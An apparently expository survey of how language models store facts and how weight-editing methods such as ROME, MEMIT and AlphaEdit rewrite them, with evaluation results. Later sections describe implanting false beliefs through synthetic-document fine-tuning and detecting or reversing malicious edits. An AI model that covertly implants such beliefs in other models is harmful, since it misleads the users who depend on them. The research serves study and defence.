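Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The other words didn't change, so the prompt still called for a city, but the model had lost much of the information about which landmark it concerned. In a restored run, they added the noise again but reset the residual stream at one token and one layer to its clean value. They did this for every token and layer. If *P* is the probability of the right answer, the two scores are:

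$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run. The total effect is then 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25, so restoring that one state recovers half of the lost probability.

Over the 1,000 statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Some states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is expected because the model makes its prediction there.

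The early site was the new discovery. When a decoder-only model processes "Needle", it has no access to the words that follow, "is in downtown". If the state at "Needle" already contains Seattle, the model recalled the city before anything in the text indicated that a city would be needed.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of only the MLP layers or only the attention layers. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

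### The severed MLP layers

Restoring a state might help because the state already contains the fact, or because it only identifies the subject and later MLP layers at the same token then supply the fact. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state.

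When Meng and colleagues severed the MLP layers, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. They saw no such transition when they severed the attention layers. They concluded that the model needs the MLP layers in the middle of the network to get from identifying the subject to recalling the fact.

The test has three weaknesses. A state restored at a higher layer has fewer MLP layers after it, so severing them should matter less there in any case. The held outputs come from a run with a garbled subject, so they may add wrong information as well as withhold the right information. Attention contributed little at this token, so it is a weak comparison. Still, the result agrees with the separate finding that restoring MLP outputs helps far more than restoring attention outputs.

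From these experiments, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that a model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Under this hypothesis, each of these layers receives a state that encodes the subject and adds properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. These additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

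### The same fact in other words

If tracing found the place where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should not move it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a July paper about a tool for exploring how models store knowledge, tried this in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer that tracing picked |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
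| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

For Elon Musk's birthplace, tracing pointed to layer 7. Benz and colleagues note that the results for rewordings mostly fell in a similar region of the network, and that firm conclusions would require studying the variation in depth. The rewordings also aren't exactly equivalent, because a structure can be the most iconic in a city, a country or a continent.

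This is a problem for anyone who wants a single layer to edit, but less of one for the original hypothesis. If a dozen neighbouring layers each add a little, the effect will rise and fall gently with depth, and a small change in the prompt can move its highest point by several layers. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a version of tracing that restores ten layers at once can only implicate a stretch of consecutive MLP layers. The post adds that traces are less decisive when the model is unsure of the next word or doesn't need to look up a fact to predict it.

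The wording of the prompt can also suggest the answer. In both Space Needle prompts in the table, "Seattle" was already among the top ten candidates by layer 2 or 3, long before the layer that tracing picked. Benz and colleagues suspect that the model was matching "Seattle" to "downtown". When they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared among the top ten that early, though tracing still picked layer 14.

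The type of corruption may matter more than the wording, since Zhang and Nanda's MLP peak almost vanished when they swapped names instead of adding noise. Noise makes the subject unrecognisable, whereas a swap replaces it with another subject the model can recall facts about. Part of the original peak may reflect the model recovering from a garbled name, which it rarely has to do in normal use.

### Blocking attention

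Geva and colleagues (2023) separated the steps of recall by blocking attention between tokens. Normally, the last token of the prompt can attend to the subject in every layer. The experimenter sets that attention to zero in a few neighbouring layers. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need to move information from the subject to the last token in those layers. Repeating the test in successive layers, and for other words in the prompt, shows in which layers the last token receives each piece of information.

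*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the account that came out of this and related work. Attention in the early layers gathers the parts of a name into the name's last token, so that the state at "Needle" represents the landmark and not a sewing tool. Early MLP layers then add many of the landmark's attributes to that state. Information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", reaches the last token of the prompt, where attention uses it to select the right attribute from the state at "Needle".

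This account keeps much of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis and mainly changes the last step. Attention selects one attribute among many instead of just copying what the MLP layers have accumulated, so a fact can be present at the subject and still be missing from the answer.

The account doesn't cover every route, though. When the relation comes after the subject, a model can also retrieve attributes at the relation's tokens and at the last token, with the help of deeper layers. Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that several separate contributions, none of which is decisive alone, add up to the right answer. An invented example with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" shows how this can work:

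| Source of the contribution | France | Paris | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components that respond to the Eiffel Tower | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Components that respond to "country" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither row alone puts France ahead. Ablating the components in the second row would leave France and Paris tied, so they would look necessary for recalling where the Eiffel Tower is. But they contain no information about the Eiffel Tower and would add the same amounts for the Colosseum.

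### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2021) made a narrower claim than Meng and colleagues, about single neurons in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. An MLP layer multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results. One can therefore think of a neuron as a lookup table entry that detects a pattern and writes the associated information to the residual stream.

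To find the neurons a model uses to recall a given fact, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. They kept the neurons that scored highly on several wordings of the fact and named them knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by less than half on average, so they can't be all that the model uses.

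Niu and colleagues later used the same kind of editing methods to change how models express certain grammatical patterns. They accept that MLP weights store complex patterns that people can interpret, but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge, and they think an explanation of recall has to include attention and the arrangement of the layers. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", but the experimental objection holds however the word is defined. If a method also finds neurons for grammar, finding neurons for a fact doesn't show that those neurons store facts in particular.

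*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that zeroing the neurons picked out by Dai and colleagues' method made the right answer more likely on 17 of 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 percentage points and by 8.0 on average. It made the answer less likely on only one. The method also picked out many of the same neurons for unrelated facts. The paper's explanation is that these neurons help the model predict common function words such as "the", which makes rarer factual answers less likely.

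Twenty prompts is a small sample, and zeroing can have odd effects. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed an attention head, the model sometimes favored the right answer more strongly. Still, a neuron that holds a fact should not generally make it harder for the model to produce that fact.

A model may also store the same fact in more than one set of neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, describe distinct sets that can each do this while helping to store other facts. Erasing one of these sets could leave the fact in place and damage several unrelated facts.

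### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the output instead of only what makes it fire. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so an experimenter can interpret that vector directly. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate it into words, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

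Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It makes the same contribution, adding "John", on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

Their first finding is that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, doing so in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still fire on many kinds of text, as the "John" neuron does, but what it adds each time usually has one meaning. That meaning depends partly on the sign of the activation. The "John" neuron works through negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its vector. Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

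The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had worried that each layer might represent concepts differently, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. A shared representation would also fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture that it matters little which middle layer stores a fact.

An experimenter usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls facts through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still readable.

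This helps more with reading facts than with locating them. The "John" neuron helps to produce a fact about password cracking, but it also supplies "John" for the Gospel, so it would be strange to say that it stores the password-cracking fact. The combination of neurons that fire together and the weights that make them do so are specific to that fact.

### Two routes to one answer

Hochman and colleagues looked for these alternative paths at the level of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes correctly with "German".

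They first tested how many layers have to process the name. They copied the state at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every later layer at the same position, so the name received no further processing. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

Next they tried to skip layers before that point. They fed the output of one layer directly into a later one and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step and stopped when the remaining ones were enough to produce the answer. To find a second path, they repeated the search without requiring it to end by the same layer.

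| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the first path can end | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the first path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The step count includes looking up the name's initial vectors. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the early steps of one path to the later steps of the other gave another path that worked.

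The first paths end much earlier than the peak at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The two experiments used different models and also measured different things. Hochman and colleagues kept the state fixed in all later layers, so attention heads in any of those layers could read it. Meng and colleagues restored the state at one layer and measured how much of the probability came back.

The last state of a path doesn't always contain everything the model needs to answer. Hochman and colleagues supplied the last state of the first path to all later layers but replaced the earlier states with ones for the wrong person, and Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts. In those cases, later tokens needed information from the name's states before the path was complete.

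The search probably misses some paths, because it takes the largest possible skip at each step and never goes back. It also checks only whether the right answer stays in first place, so a path can pass even if that answer's lead is narrow. The depth of the second path depends partly on the method. When the researchers removed the misleading Bill Gates activations, the second path in Llama ended on average at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9, though its length hardly changed.

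More importantly, they don't know whether a model ever uses the second path in a normal run. It might be a working alternative, or it might be left over from training and have an effect only when an experimenter forces the name through it.

### What "stored here" can mean

Suppose layers 3 and 5 together are enough to recall Merkel's mother tongue, and so are layers 9 and 14. Ablating layer 5 leaves the answer intact, because layers 9 and 14 can still recall it. If both layers 5 and 14 are ablated, the model can't recall the answer. Keeping only layer 5 isn't enough, since it needs layer 3.

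The statement "the fact is stored in layer 5" is therefore false if it means that the model needs layer 5 or that layer 5 alone is enough. It is true if it means that layer 5 belongs to a set of layers that together are enough, but by that definition the fact is also stored in layer 14, which the model may never use to recall it. Defining storage as contributing in a normal run would exclude layers the model doesn't use, but it would include components like the ones that promote every country.

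In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, restoring the state at layer 15 on the last subject token undoes nearly half of the damage from the noise, on average. This shows that the state carries information needed to recall the fact. But the state is a sum of everything the earlier layers have added at that position, so the result doesn't identify which weights supplied the information.

Whether a model seems to have stored a fact also depends on the form of the prompt. A model that has learned "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail on "The capital of X:". In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two models in two stages to find out why. In the first stage, one model was trained on each fact in five forms and the other only on statements. In the second, both received identical training on statements of new facts.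 They then completed statements of the new facts about equally well, but their performance on the other forms differed sharply.

The cause seems to lie in the model's state just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues asked for the same fact in two ways, the model trained on five forms produced more similar states at that point. By changing this state, they could make a model retrieve a fact it had failed to retrieve, or stop it from retrieving one it had learned. The same change worked across different facts and relations, such as capitals and currencies. Changing the state only while the model was learning the new facts also affected later retrieval.

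A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. This matters for "unlearning", or training a model to forget hazardous material. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

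## Rewriting a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues tested their conjecture about the middle MLP layers by rewriting facts in one of them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single weight matrix. After the edit, a model that used to place the Space Needle in Seattle might place it in Paris. They built ROME to study how models store facts and warned that it was not a practical way to update models on a large scale. Other researchers have since tried to use methods derived from ROME for large-scale updates, because retraining a model whenever facts change is expensive.

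### The matrix as a memory

An MLP layer's second matrix, *W*, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. ROME treats this step as a lookup. The activations at the last token of a subject's name are the key *k*, and the output *Wk* is the value, a vector that carries what the layer recalls about the subject. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.)

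Suppose training has stored many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and the values as the columns of *V*, and has made *WK* as close to *V* as possible. ROME looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns a chosen value *v*∗ for one key *k*∗ and otherwise keeps the error as small as it can:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

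Write *C* for *KK*ᵀ, which records how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. The solution then takes four steps:

1. *W* has the smallest possible error, so the derivative of the error at *W* is zero. This gives *WC* = *VK*ᵀ.
2. With the new condition, the derivative no longer has to be zero, but it can only point along the condition. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, *ŴC* − *VK*ᵀ = Λ*k*∗ᵀ for some vector Λ.
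3. Subtracting the equation in step 1 leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the new matrix.
4. The condition *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗ then fixes Λ.

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. The formula depends on the pairs that training stored only through *C*. Nobody can list all those pairs, but Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

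The key is the average of the neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, measured with the name placed after each of 50 short random passages. The value is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, found by gradient descent with the weights held fixed. A penalty discourages vectors that also change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a landmark.

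### An edit with two neurons

The arithmetic is easy to follow if the layer has only two neurons and two outputs. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 2). The old value is (1, 0), so Λ is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

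The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now also returns (0, 2). If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle, (0.6, 0.8) might stand for another Seattle landmark with a similar key, which the edited weights now also place in Paris.

In general, an edit changes the value of any other key *k* by a fraction of the change it makes to the edited one:

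$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

For (0.6, 0.8) that fraction is 0.6. In a real model, *C* isn't the identity, and its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many stored keys share. The edit therefore disturbs common keys less and rare ones more. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it can hold far more keys that hardly overlap.

### The first tests

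Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose. They used three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, ones for which the old answer is true, on which the old answer still beats the new one. After each of 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL, they measured:

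| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits made by plain fine-tuning carried over to new wordings but also changed most of the neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes preserved those facts, but the edit then often failed on a paraphrase. Only ROME did well on both. When Meng and colleagues used it to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician". It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer GPT-2 XL had given before the edit.

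These scores are easy to satisfy, since an edit counts as effective even if the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%. With ROME, however, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt and 63 points more probable on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers who compared generated texts found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

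ROME's edits also work in only one direction. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's city, the model still outputs "the Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's landmark, unless the experimenter makes a second edit.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME's formula allows one new pair, and running it again for each new fact goes badly. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT, which inserts many facts in one calculation. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise and minimises the summed error on old and new pairs together. If *K*₁ holds the new keys and *R* holds the difference between each wanted value and the one *W* returns now, the change to the matrix is

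$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*C*₀ has the same role as *C*, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-neuron layer with *C*₀ equal to the identity, the edited key returns (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the target value. The output for the related key (0.6, 0.8) also moves half as far as it did under ROME.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because each edit changes the input to the next layer, MEMIT recalculates the keys before editing each layer.

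After MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of questions about those facts correctly, and 89.7% when the questions were paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME once for each fact instead gave an accuracy of 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones, which was worse than even ordinary fine-tuning.

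AlphaEdit starts from the same calculation but tries to rule out side effects instead of weighing them against the edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of *K*₀ and build a projection matrix *P* for which *PK*₀ = 0. If every change to the weights has the form Δ*P*, the protected keys keep their values:

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

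Suppose the protected key in the two-neuron layer is (0.6, 0.8). The edit may then respond only to the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep the change small, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) returns (0, 2), and (0.6, 0.8) returns itself again. But the unprotected key (0, 1), whose output ROME had not changed, now returns (0.75, −0.5).

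In a real layer, the protected keys would usually leave no direction completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys have only very small components along it, so the guarantee is only approximate. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% on CounterFact, against 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's specificity was also higher than MEMIT's, but it had fallen from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. Presumably the Wikipedia sample didn't cover the keys of many neighbouring facts.

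### Why long sequences of edits fail

Updates to a real system would arrive over months, so the order of the edits matters as much as their number. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked the damage edit by edit.

The 2024 paper reports that GPT-J's scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily as MEMIT inserted up to 2,000 facts one at a time, much as they had with ROME. New edits also erased earlier ones, though MEMIT erased just over a third as many as ROME.

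*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AlphaEdit. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits, and the model's general language ability collapsed. When the researchers calculated the edits jointly, the model still worked after 10,000 edits.

They explain the difference by how far the weights can drift. A matrix with a single entry is enough to show the idea. Suppose every key is 1, the old keys contribute 1 to *C*₀, and each edit asks for a change of 1 in the output:

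| How the method treats earlier edits | Change to the weight | Total after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (MEMIT, one edit at a time) | Each edit adds 1/2 | 500 |
| Counts their keys among those to preserve | Edit *t* adds 1/(*t* + 1) | About 6.5 |
| Solves for all edits jointly | The total is *t*/(*t* + 1) | Just under 1 |

In the first case the drift grows in proportion to the number of edits, in the second it grows logarithmically, and in the third it stays within a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for the largest possible drift in full matrices. These are worst cases, so a particular sequence of edits may do much less harm.

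Their remedy keeps a running total of the keys and measures each new edit against the original weights instead of the already edited ones. After every edit, the matrix matches what a joint calculation over all the edits so far would have produced, apart from rounding errors, which can build up. This avoids repeating the whole calculation and removes the penalty for editing in sequence, but the result can be no better than a joint edit.

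### Measuring the side effects

The damage an edit seems to do depends heavily on how it is measured. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to test whether unrelated knowledge has survived an edit. An unedited Llama 3 model gave answers consistent with the dataset's on only about 33% of them, so it had no correct knowledge for an edit to damage on the other 67%.

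The usual scoring hides this. It supplies the beginning of the right answer and checks whether the model predicts the next token, which is often possible without knowing the fact. After "Massachusetts", for example, "Institute of Technology" is a good guess whatever the question was. By this measure, the unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't.

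CounterFact's specificity score, by contrast, is too lenient. It compares only the old answer with the new one, so an edited model passes even if it now prefers a third answer that is also wrong. The researchers recommend comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, used a stricter test of this kind, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and also measured general ability on five benchmarks, including mathematics and translation:

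| Method | Edits recalled | Paraphrases | Unrelated predictions kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| LocFT-BF (fine-tuning) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD (fine-tuning) | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

KLOD, their own method, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. This kept far more of the model intact, but more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed, and the edits carried over to paraphrases less often. The comparison also favours the fine-tuning methods in one respect, because KLOD and LocFT-BF trained on all 3,000 edits together, several times over, whereas AlphaEdit processed them in batches of 100.

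### Asking the question normally

Success rates have the same problem as the scores for side effects. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then asked the questions in a realistic way. Six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the usual test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. WISE, in the last column, stores edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged.

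| Test, with each change added to those above | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The third row shows results without teacher forcing. For example, the correct answer to the question of whom the photographer Grete Stern married is "Horacio Coppola". If the model starts with the wrong first name, the usual test, which uses teacher forcing, still supplies "Horacio" before checking the surname.

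The last row makes the biggest difference. The usual test cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one, so it misses anything the model writes after that. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then repeated the name over and over. Its problem was failing to stop more than failing to learn the fact. But another model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

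The 38.5% average also understates how well ROME and MEMIT did, because it includes a method that succeeded on only 1.2% of questions. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, slightly below a fine-tuning method at 61.1%. But after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models and MEMIT's was no higher than 0.2%, while the fine-tuning method still averaged 40.5%.

### Consequences of the new fact

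A model can repeat an edited fact and still fail to apply it to related questions. If an edit gives a company a new chief executive, the model's answer to "Where was the company's chief executive born?" should change too. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects. Zhong and colleagues (2023) built the MQuAKE benchmark from questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies as evidence that edits generalise poorly and leave a model's answers inconsistent.

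This may be easier in some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that have a large lookup table with a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits the entries in this table and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It first generates several wordings of each fact, because different wordings can use different entries. It then solves for all the changes together, with a larger penalty for changing entries that many other texts use.

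After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model of this type, the new facts carried over to 97.0% of paraphrases, compared with 67.1% for the best alternative. Specificity stayed close to its original level. On MQuAKE, the model was almost three times as accurate as with the best competing method when it could write out its reasoning, but did about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model when it had to answer at once. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the written steps, each of which mentions a fact and so looks up its edited entry. The table therefore seems to make a new fact easier to find again, but to do little for a model that has to combine facts without writing out its reasoning.

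### Does the model believe it?

An edited fact can also look different from other knowledge inside the model. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be sorted by size. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that after a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost parallel to the edit. Deleting the 11 largest pieces, which requires no knowledge of what the edit was, restored the original answer in 94% of cases. This worked less well in newer models, with best recovery rates of 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. The researchers also trained a model to name the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone, with 99% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. This could help detect malicious edits.

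In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds an implanted fact by checking whether it uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it in its activations as it represents true facts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by writing the fact into the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, or fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents.

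For the last method, another language model writes about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts, all written as if the false fact were true. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers mixed these texts with the same number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model trained on them tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

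The model trained on documents applied the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false temperature also influenced its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept its implanted beliefs even after a warning that its training had included something false, or after several rounds of argument with another model. A persuasive prompt worked about as well on related tasks, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, and might implant one aspect of the story without the rest.

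The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which can only link a subject to a new object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each multi-paragraph story into single sentences of that form, and some facts fit it badly. But supplying more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help. The small size of the edit doesn't seem to be the problem either, because training on documents also worked when the researchers restricted the weight changes to rank one, though this required training for ten times as long. Such changes usually affect many matrices instead of a few, but the result suggests that what the model learns from matters more than the size of the change.

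A model trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in related reasoning. Changing how credible the documents' sources looked made little difference.

Even this method had trouble with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Probes could also be trained to distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the models disbelieved the falsehoods, because the probes may have detected some peculiarity of the synthetic documents.

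An alternative that would take less work is to train a model once to believe whatever facts appear in a specially marked part of its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this works better than an ordinary prompt, but that under pushback over several turns the belief is weaker than one instilled by training on documents about that particular fact.

### What a correct edit would be

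All these tests require knowing what an edited model should answer, and Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody knows. Researchers want an edited model to stay consistent, so they face the problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution.

Suppose a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. Both could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. Marking "American" as the right answer for Obama in a benchmark is therefore arbitrary. Even ordinary edits have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places.

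The right response to an edit also depends on what the model already believes. A person who has seen every object in the world but one, and has seen only black ravens, can be certain that all ravens are black if the last object turns out to be a green apple. Someone with billions of objects still to see learns almost nothing about ravens from the same apple. Researchers would therefore need to know an edited model's background beliefs to judge whether it has drawn the right conclusion, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

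Editing datasets also leave out context. For example, an instruction to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" includes no source or evidence. A person who heard this claim might conclude that someone had moved the tower, that London has a tower of the same name, or that the speaker was wrong. There is also some doubt about whose belief an edit changes, since a language model can express the views of many people depending on the prompt.

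To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave the same data to a Bayesian model, which uses the rules of probability to calculate the correct probabilities after each new fact. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones, so edits fell short in this artificial setting even though the goal was well defined.

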